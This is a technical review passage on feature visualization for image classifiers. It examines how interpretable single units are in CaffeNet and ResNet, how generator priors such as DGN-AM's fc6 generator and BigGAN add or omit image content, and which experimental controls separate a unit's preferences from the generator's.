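The experiment's criterion partly explains the 4% result. Zhou and colleagues accepted "blue" or "vertical lines" as a theme, while Gale and colleagues counted a panel with only a common color or texture as a "no". A conv5 unit with a clear preference for striped fabric would pass Zhou and colleagues' test but fail Gale and colleagues' test. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which synthesizes images for units in the ResNet50 network, starts from the hypothesis that hidden units respond to intermediate-level features rather than complete objects. If that is right, the 4% figure is fair, but most hidden units were bound to fail Gale and colleagues' test.

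The excluded themes don't explain the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues found 15 pool5 units devoted to dogs in their ImageNet network, more than the 11 conv5 units for which people in the PPGN experiment agreed on any object. Zhou's workers saw real photographs with the relevant region highlighted, while people in the PPGN experiment saw synthetic images, and Gale and colleagues describe no highlighting. People who don't know which tenth of a picture matters may well miss what the pictures share. Zhou and colleagues also used a different standard of agreement, allowing up to a quarter of the regions not to fit the theme.

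A unit may also have several themes. Someone looking at a panel of faces and house windows could reasonably judge that it has a theme or that it doesn't, so a unit with two clear preferences can look like a unit with none. Recent work calls such units polysemantic and treats them as common. *DUNE* (2026) describes a vision-network unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) discusses a case in which three runs of activation maximization on one unit, with slightly different starting points and objectives, produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Anyone who saw only one of these images would have been misled about what the unit responds to.

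Images for fc6 units are harder to interpret for a further reason, which Gale and colleagues don't discuss. The generator's input, called the code, is a list of 4,096 fc6 values. When the target network is also the encoder, as it is by default, each fc6 unit therefore corresponds to one entry of the code. The search can excite a unit by raising its entry, because encoding the generated image gives back roughly the same code. The resulting image comes from a code with one unusually high value, and the other 4,095 values still determine most of the image.

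Dosovitskiy and Brox had found that the information in fc6 lies mainly in which units are active together. If the layer represents a butterfly as a combination of active units, no single unit has to represent a butterfly, and the panel for one unit may not contain a recognizable object. The generator is a less likely cause of the low score in fc6 than in conv5, because it was trained on fc6 values. The two layers scored about the same, so the shortcut through the code doesn't seem to have helped or hurt much.

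### Later tests of single units

Other researchers have since used tests that don't depend on naming an object. As *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes, people see images that strongly excite a unit and images that barely excite it, then choose which of two new images excites it more. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on 80 units from each of nine vision models. People chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

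These scores are far higher than the 4% and 3% from the PPGN experiment, partly because any regularity can help, including color and texture. Another part of the difference is an artifact of the test. Colin and colleagues repeated it with the strongly exciting images replaced by ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit prefers. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer by looking at what the unit does *not* respond to. The original scores are still more than 20 points above these baselines, so people do learn something about single units from examples. Predicting a unit's response in this way is much easier than saying what the unit detects.

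The quality of the synthetic images may also affect the answer. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a newer visualization method and tested it with 58 people, whose tasks included rating how well the images for hidden units matched photographs that excite those units. It reports that people found its images easier to understand than those of an earlier method. Nobody has repeated Gale and colleagues' experiment with a better generator, so we don't know how many of the "no" answers were due to the quality of PPGN's images and how many to the units themselves.

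Much of the field has responded by moving away from single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a shift toward "features", which can be directions in a layer's whole activation space and so involve many units. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Colin and colleagues used these directions for their main study because single units are so often polysemantic. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that excite it, and heatmaps of where it responds. They then clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86.

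The study did not compare its results with those for single units in the same networks, so it doesn't show how much the change of unit helped. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the evidence on how interpretable these features are as inconclusive, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure interpretability.

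## How much of each image came from the generator

Everything the images suggested about class units and hidden units depends on the second network that generated them. In a section title of their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the images show what the units prefer or what the prior prefers. A single image can show both, because the generator can affect it in several ways.

The generator can add something that the unit doesn't need. In the three-pixel example, the second pixel rose along with the first although it had no effect on the unit, and the generator could have added the grass in the "lawn mower" image in the same way. The generator can also hide something that the unit does respond to. DGN-AM draws faces badly, so it may never show a facial detail that a unit responds to. Finally, the generator can make a real preference easier to recognize. A pixel search may excite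 the "bell pepper" unit with scattered patches of shiny skin, while a search through the generator may produce a recognizable pepper.

Researchers use a generator to make the images legible, but it can also add features the unit doesn't respond to or omit features it does. To check for an addition, a researcher can remove the feature and see whether the activation falls. To find an omission, the researcher has to look for images that excite the unit but that the generator doesn't produce.

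### Networks trained on altered photographs

The main test keeps the generator and changes the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half of these were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered ImageNet photographs. Each network had its own alteration:

| Alteration | DGN-AM images for the altered classes |
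|---|---|
| Each photograph cut into quarters and put back together in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Color channels reordered from RGB to BRG, so that red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red | Objects in the reordered colors |
| Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 | Objects with the fine detail washed out |

DGN-AM was run on both halves of each network, using the same generator as in the other experiments. The images for the ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colors and sharp textures.

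This is good evidence that the generator can draw unnatural images, because it was trained only on intact, sharp photographs in normal colors, with a discriminator that penalized anything unlike them. The two halves of a network share the same hidden layers and generator, so neither the hidden layers nor the generator can explain why the images differ. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to find bugs. If a program reorders the color channels before images reach the classifier, the mistake might not show up in accuracy scores, but the preferred images would have the wrong colors.

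Xiao and Kreiman reached a similar conclusion about the fc6 generator using units whose preferences they knew in advance. They built these units by combining copies of filters from AlexNet's first layer across the image, with positive weights inside a central disk and negative weights in a ring around it. The best image for such a unit has the filter's pattern in the disk and nothing in the ring that would excite the filter. Their gradient-free search produced patterns confined to the disk, and the patterns changed size when the disk did. The search also found the preferred arrangement for a unit that responded to a horizontal pattern in the center and a vertical one around it.

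None of these experiments measures the generator's share of an ordinary image, because in all of them the unit's response works against what the generator would otherwise draw. Training the network with blurred classes to distinguish a blurred cardoon from an ordinary one made its units sensitive to blur. The labels in the canonical-image experiment had a similar effect. When a unit responds less to sharp edges, the gradient pushes the code away from them. But if a "lawn mower" unit's response doesn't depend on the ground, it gives no gradient there, and the generator can fill in the ground from what it learned about photographs. The altered networks therefore show that a unit's response can override the generator, but they don't show what happens in parts of the image that don't affect the response.

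A more direct experiment would be to run DGN-AM on a network trained on objects pasted onto random scenes. Grass would then no longer help the network identify lawn mowers, so any grass in its lawn mower images would probably come from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues report no such experiment. They also judged the altered-class images by eye and don't say how many of the 1,000 altered units in each network clearly showed the alteration.

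### Copies of training photographs

The generator could also contribute by reproducing photographs it has memorized. In one of the five public NIPS 2016 reviews of the DGN-AM paper, the reviewer found it unclear to what extent the method only retrieves training images "and small variations thereof".

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such copies by finding the closest training photograph in the same class as each synthetic image. They measured distance in pixels and in the features of each of CaffeNet's eight layers. Feature distances are useful because a slightly shifted copy can be far from the original in pixels. The researchers saw no evidence of memorization.

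In terms of distance, searching within a class is an easier test to pass than searching the whole training set, because the nearest photograph in the whole set is always at least as close as the nearest in one class. The paper describes it as a much harder test, presumably because a photograph of the same thing is more likely to look like the synthetic image. But the search could have missed a copy of a photograph filed under another label. This gap is small, though ImageNet does have classes that contain the same objects, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

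Activation values are separate evidence against copying. Xiao and Kreiman's image for the "goldfish" unit activated it far more than any ImageNet photograph did, so the image can't be an exact copy of one. It could still be a near copy with small changes that raise the activation, although the search started from random codes and its objective doesn't reward closeness to a photograph.

Ruling out copies doesn't rule out additions. A generator can learn that lawn mowers stand on grass without storing any particular picture of one.

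### From CaffeNet to GoogLeNet to ResNet-50

Nguyen and colleagues also kept the generator and replaced the target with deeper classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They used the 22-layer GoogLeNet and the 50-layer ResNet-50, whose skip connections let signals bypass some layers. The images were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet, and worst for ResNet-50.

This order is the reverse of the networks' order by accuracy. GoogLeNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 88.9% of images and ResNet-50 for 93.3%, and both are more accurate than CaffeNet. Among networks with CaffeNet's architecture, those that generalized better had tended to yield better images. Image quality therefore can't be used to tell which of two different architectures has learned more.

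The paper offers two explanations for the decline. The generator may suit networks that resemble its encoder, and GoogLeNet is closer to CaffeNet in design than ResNet is. Or the gradient may deteriorate as it passes back through more layers. A further complication, according to the 2019 survey, is that networks of different depths often need different search settings to give their best images.

Xiao and Kreiman's gradient-free search helps separate these explanations because it never backpropagates through the target. They used the same fc6 generator on five deeper classifiers, including ResNets with 152 and 269 layers, and tested 100 units in each of four layers per network. For each unit, they divided the activation of the synthetic image by the highest activation from 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs. In 18 of the 20 layers, the synthetic images activated the units significantly more strongly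 than the best photographs did. The exceptions were early layers of two networks from the Inception family.

The generator can therefore produce images that strongly excite units in networks unlike its encoder. This makes it less likely that DGN-AM was limited by the generator's range of images, and more likely that it was limited by the gradient or the search settings. But Xiao and Kreiman measured activation, while Nguyen and colleagues judged how recognizable the images were, and DGN-AM had shown no correlation between the two. The ResNet units may also respond strongly to things that people can't easily recognize, in which case a worse-looking image might be an accurate one.

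Two NIPS reviewers thought the weak transfer limited the method's usefulness. One pointed out that users would have to train a new generator for each architecture to get the best results.

### One classifier in three roles

The default setup uses CaffeNet in three roles. It is the encoder whose fc6 values the generator learned to invert, the network whose pool5 features define one of the generator's training losses, and the target network whose units the researchers visualize. Another NIPS reviewer, who called the paper the best of that round, wrote that the relationship between the generator and the encoder is "the crux of much of the Results" and asked for a fuller explanation.

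The overlap makes the search for a class unit much simpler than it looks. Let $f$ stand for the layers of CaffeNet above fc6, so that the unit's value on an image $x$ is $f(E(x))$. If encoding a generated image gives back roughly the code that produced it, then

$$a(G(h)) = f(E(G(h))) \approx f(h)$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the image, so the search is for fc6 values that excite the unit through only two layers of weights. As long as the same fc7 units stay active, $f$ is linear in $h$. The generator mostly turns the code selected by this search into an image. Decoding a code into an image and encoding it again does not recover the code exactly, even when the code comes from a photograph, so the search in DGN-AM is not quite this simple. But the approximation shows why CaffeNet is an unusually easy target.

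Xiao and Kreiman suggested in 2019 that generators built on the features of convolutional networks might suit those networks unusually well, because the activation might be a simple, perhaps locally linear, function of the code. They proposed testing generators not built on these features, such as BigGAN.

The approximation also shows how grass could appear in the image. If the layers above fc6 respond only to the fc6 values that represent the mower, the search raises those values and changes the others only by shrinking them. The generator then produces a complete image from the code. Because it learned to do this from photographs, it will tend to include grass if photographs with similar fc6 values usually contained grass.

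The pool5 loss trained the generator to reproduce the image details that CaffeNet's convolutional layers preserve. The generator could learn the details those layers discard only from the pixel loss and the discriminator, so it may not draw them reliably. If another classifier depends on some of these details, the generated images could leave out part of what its units respond to, and the omission would be hard to notice.

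The training data matter less, at least for activation. Xiao and Kreiman found that the ImageNet generator's images produced higher activations than any ImageNet photograph in all four layers they tested in PlacesCNN, a scene classifier with CaffeNet's architecture. A generator trained on scene photographs did about as well on both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN. These tests changed the training photographs but not the architecture, so they don't address the overlap between the generator's features and the target's.

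### Warnings about learned priors

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert made the best-known criticism of learned priors in *Feature Visualization*. They arrange methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from unconstrained searches to photographs from a dataset, with learned priors next to the photographs. Stronger constraints make images more realistic and more connected to how the network works in real use, but leave them "at risk of misleading correlations". They credit learned priors with the most photorealistic results, but warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

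The argument weakens one of the main reasons for synthesizing images, which was to settle questions that photographs leave open, such as whether a unit responds to the mower or the grass. The more closely a prior matches the statistics of photographs, the more of their ambiguity it brings back. Olah and colleagues don't report any measurement of how often this happens.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2019 survey, writing that a powerful prior may raise the risk of misleading images and that a feature in an image may come from the prior, the target network, or both. They call for rigorous ways to evaluate the methods and cite the altered-image networks as their own check.

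No NIPS reviewer directly asked whether particular features came from the generator. The closest question came from a reviewer who noticed that activation and recognizability were not correlated, and asked why making images more recognizable should improve our understanding of a unit if recognizable images aren't the ones that excite it most. The reviewer gave the example of a grasshopper's auditory neuron, whose most effective sound would be completely outside the grasshopper's natural environment. A prior that restricts the search to natural inputs would miss such a sound.

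Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the trade-off into a formula. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the response of a unit or other feature. Among all distributions whose average response reaches a chosen level, they pick the one closest to $p$, measured by KL divergence. The solution is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

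where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\beta = 0$, $q$ is just the distribution of natural images, and raising $\beta$ favors images with higher responses. PPGN samples from a distribution of the same form if the exponent on its prior is one and $s$ is the log of the softmax probability. The usual alternative is to keep only images above a threshold, as in the PPGN grids. In a two-dimensional toy model, this cutoff moved the distribution farther from the natural one than the formula did for the same average response. At the highest response level they tried, the distances were 0.62 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

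The formula is a sensible compromise between realism and activation, but it doesn't remove additions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one photograph in 1,000 shows a lawn mower, and that grass appears in 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Let the unit respond to mowers and completely ignore grass. With $\beta$ at about 11.5, mowers appear in 99% of the images from $q$, and the share with grass is

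$$0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.2 \approx 0.89$$

Grass now appears in 89% of the images, up from 20%, although it has no effect on the unit. This happens even with a perfect model of natural images and perfect sampling, so better generators alone can't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues measure faithfulness by how strongly the images activate the feature, so the grass doesn't lower the score.

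Newer methods can add content in other ways. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a search inside a diffusion model that starts from an image steered toward the target feature. Anything in the starting image that doesn't lower the feature's activation may remain in the final image.

### The same unit through two generators

If researchers search two generators with different biases for images that excite the same unit, the features those images share are more likely to come from the unit. Wang and Ponce (2026) made this comparison with the fc6 generator and BigGAN in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*.

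The two generators have nearly opposite strengths. Wang and Ponce measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in a trained network. A lower distance means the generated images are more similar to ImageNet photographs.

| Images | Distance to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, given real class codes | about 10 |
| BigGAN, given random class codes | about 44 |
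| fc6 generator, given random codes | about 197 |
| Random noise | about 380 to 416 |

The fc6 generator's score probably understates its realism in DGN-AM, because Wang and Ponce drew its codes from a Gaussian, even though the generator has no defined distribution of valid inputs. It did much better at reconstructing a given photograph. BigGAN tended to produce something like an object whatever the target was.

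For each artificial network unit, Wang and Ponce ran ten searches per generator, using both gradient ascent and an evolutionary algorithm. The fc6 generator reached higher activations in every layer they tested, including the final object-classification layer. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image perturbations, the difference was smaller near the output than in the earlier layers. Images that the two generators produced for the same unit were more alike than images for different units.

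BigGAN's images look more realistic, but they activate the units less and miss some of what excites them. Wang and Ponce attribute the fc6 generator's advantage to the artificial networks' bias toward texture. It may instead do well because its code space comes from a similar classifier, as Xiao and Kreiman had suggested, or because it can draw a wider range of images. Wang and Ponce argue that the fc6 generator isn't just easier to steer, because it would then have outperformed BigGAN in every area of the monkey brain, and it didn't. That argument doesn't apply to the artificial networks, where it outperformed BigGAN in every layer. They acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture, training objective and features, and that they didn't isolate which of these mattered.

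They ran the same paired searches on recording sites in the visual cortex of monkeys, and the results for one site clearly show content added by a generator. The search with the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface, and the search with BigGAN produced a birdlike creature on grass. The neurons responded about equally to both. Both images contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in BigGAN's image. Someone who saw only BigGAN's image would probably have concluded that the site responds to birds, but the response didn't depend on the bird or the grass.

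A generator can also leave out features that a neuron responds to. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the fc6 search raised the response at all ten sites tested, and the BigGAN search at none. V1 neurons respond to simple local patterns, which BigGAN, a generator of complete objects, may be unable to draw on their own. In a later area, the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators did about equally well, succeeding in 67 and 65 of 106 sessions.

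Images from the same site were only slightly more alike than images from different sites. Wang and Ponce compared the final images in the feature space of a trained network, where the average similarity was 0.414 for same-site pairs and 0.397 for different-site pairs. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation, so most of what this measure captures didn't depend on which site had guided the search. The similarity was concentrated in small regions, which fits the example of the curved edge. They therefore recommend using several generators, to avoid reading too much into image features that come from a single one.

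### Claims about a unit and their controls

Some conclusions need little protection against the generator, while others can't rest on its images alone:

| Claim about a unit | Support from the images alone | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds strongly to this image | Strong, because the network's output can be read directly | Compare the activation with the best photographs |
| Two units of one network respond to different things | Good | Same generator and settings, several starting codes, and judges who don't know which unit is which |
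| The unit responds to one particular feature of the image | Weak | Remove the feature, then show it alone, in photographs and synthetic images |
| The unit needs the whole object | Weak | Rearrange the object's parts |
| The unit doesn't respond to a feature missing from its images | Very weak | Photographs of the feature, and a second generator or a weaker prior |
| One architecture has learned better features than another | None | A generator for each network, with both generators used on both networks |

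When two units' images are made with the same generator and settings, a consistent difference between the images must come from the units, but the generator may have added to it. If one image shows a mower on grass and the other a lipstick on a white background, the units differ, but possibly neither responds to its background.

The most direct way to test whether the generator added a feature is to remove the feature and measure the unit's value again, which requires no new training. In the linear example, changing only the second pixel would leave the unit's value the same, showing that the generator supplied that pixel's value. For the "lawn mower" unit, a researcher could replace the grass in the synthetic image with gravel. If the unit's value hardly changes, the grass was unnecessary. If it falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have left edges or other traces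 that affect the unit. Photographs of real mowers on gravel avoid that problem. In a similar experiment with the captioning network, Nguyen and colleagues removed the bird from a real photograph, and the caption still mentioned one.

Xiao and Kreiman similarly argue that even a diverse set of optimal images from their own method can't by itself separate the features that drive a unit from those it tolerates, or show how the response depends on context. They treat the images as a source of hypotheses to test. Their synthetic images also activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so a feature that matters at those levels may matter less at the activations a unit reaches in ordinary use. Repeating the removal test on photographs that produce moderate activations would show whether it does.

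Comparing architectures requires the most demanding control, which is to train one generator to invert CaffeNet and another to invert ResNet-50, and then use each on both networks. If each network gives its best images with its own generator, the match between generator and target explains the decline that Nguyen and colleagues saw. If ResNet-50 gives worse images with both, the cause is the network or the search. Nguyen and colleagues considered it impractical in 2016 to train a generator for every network, and left open the problem of finding a prior that works equally well across architectures.
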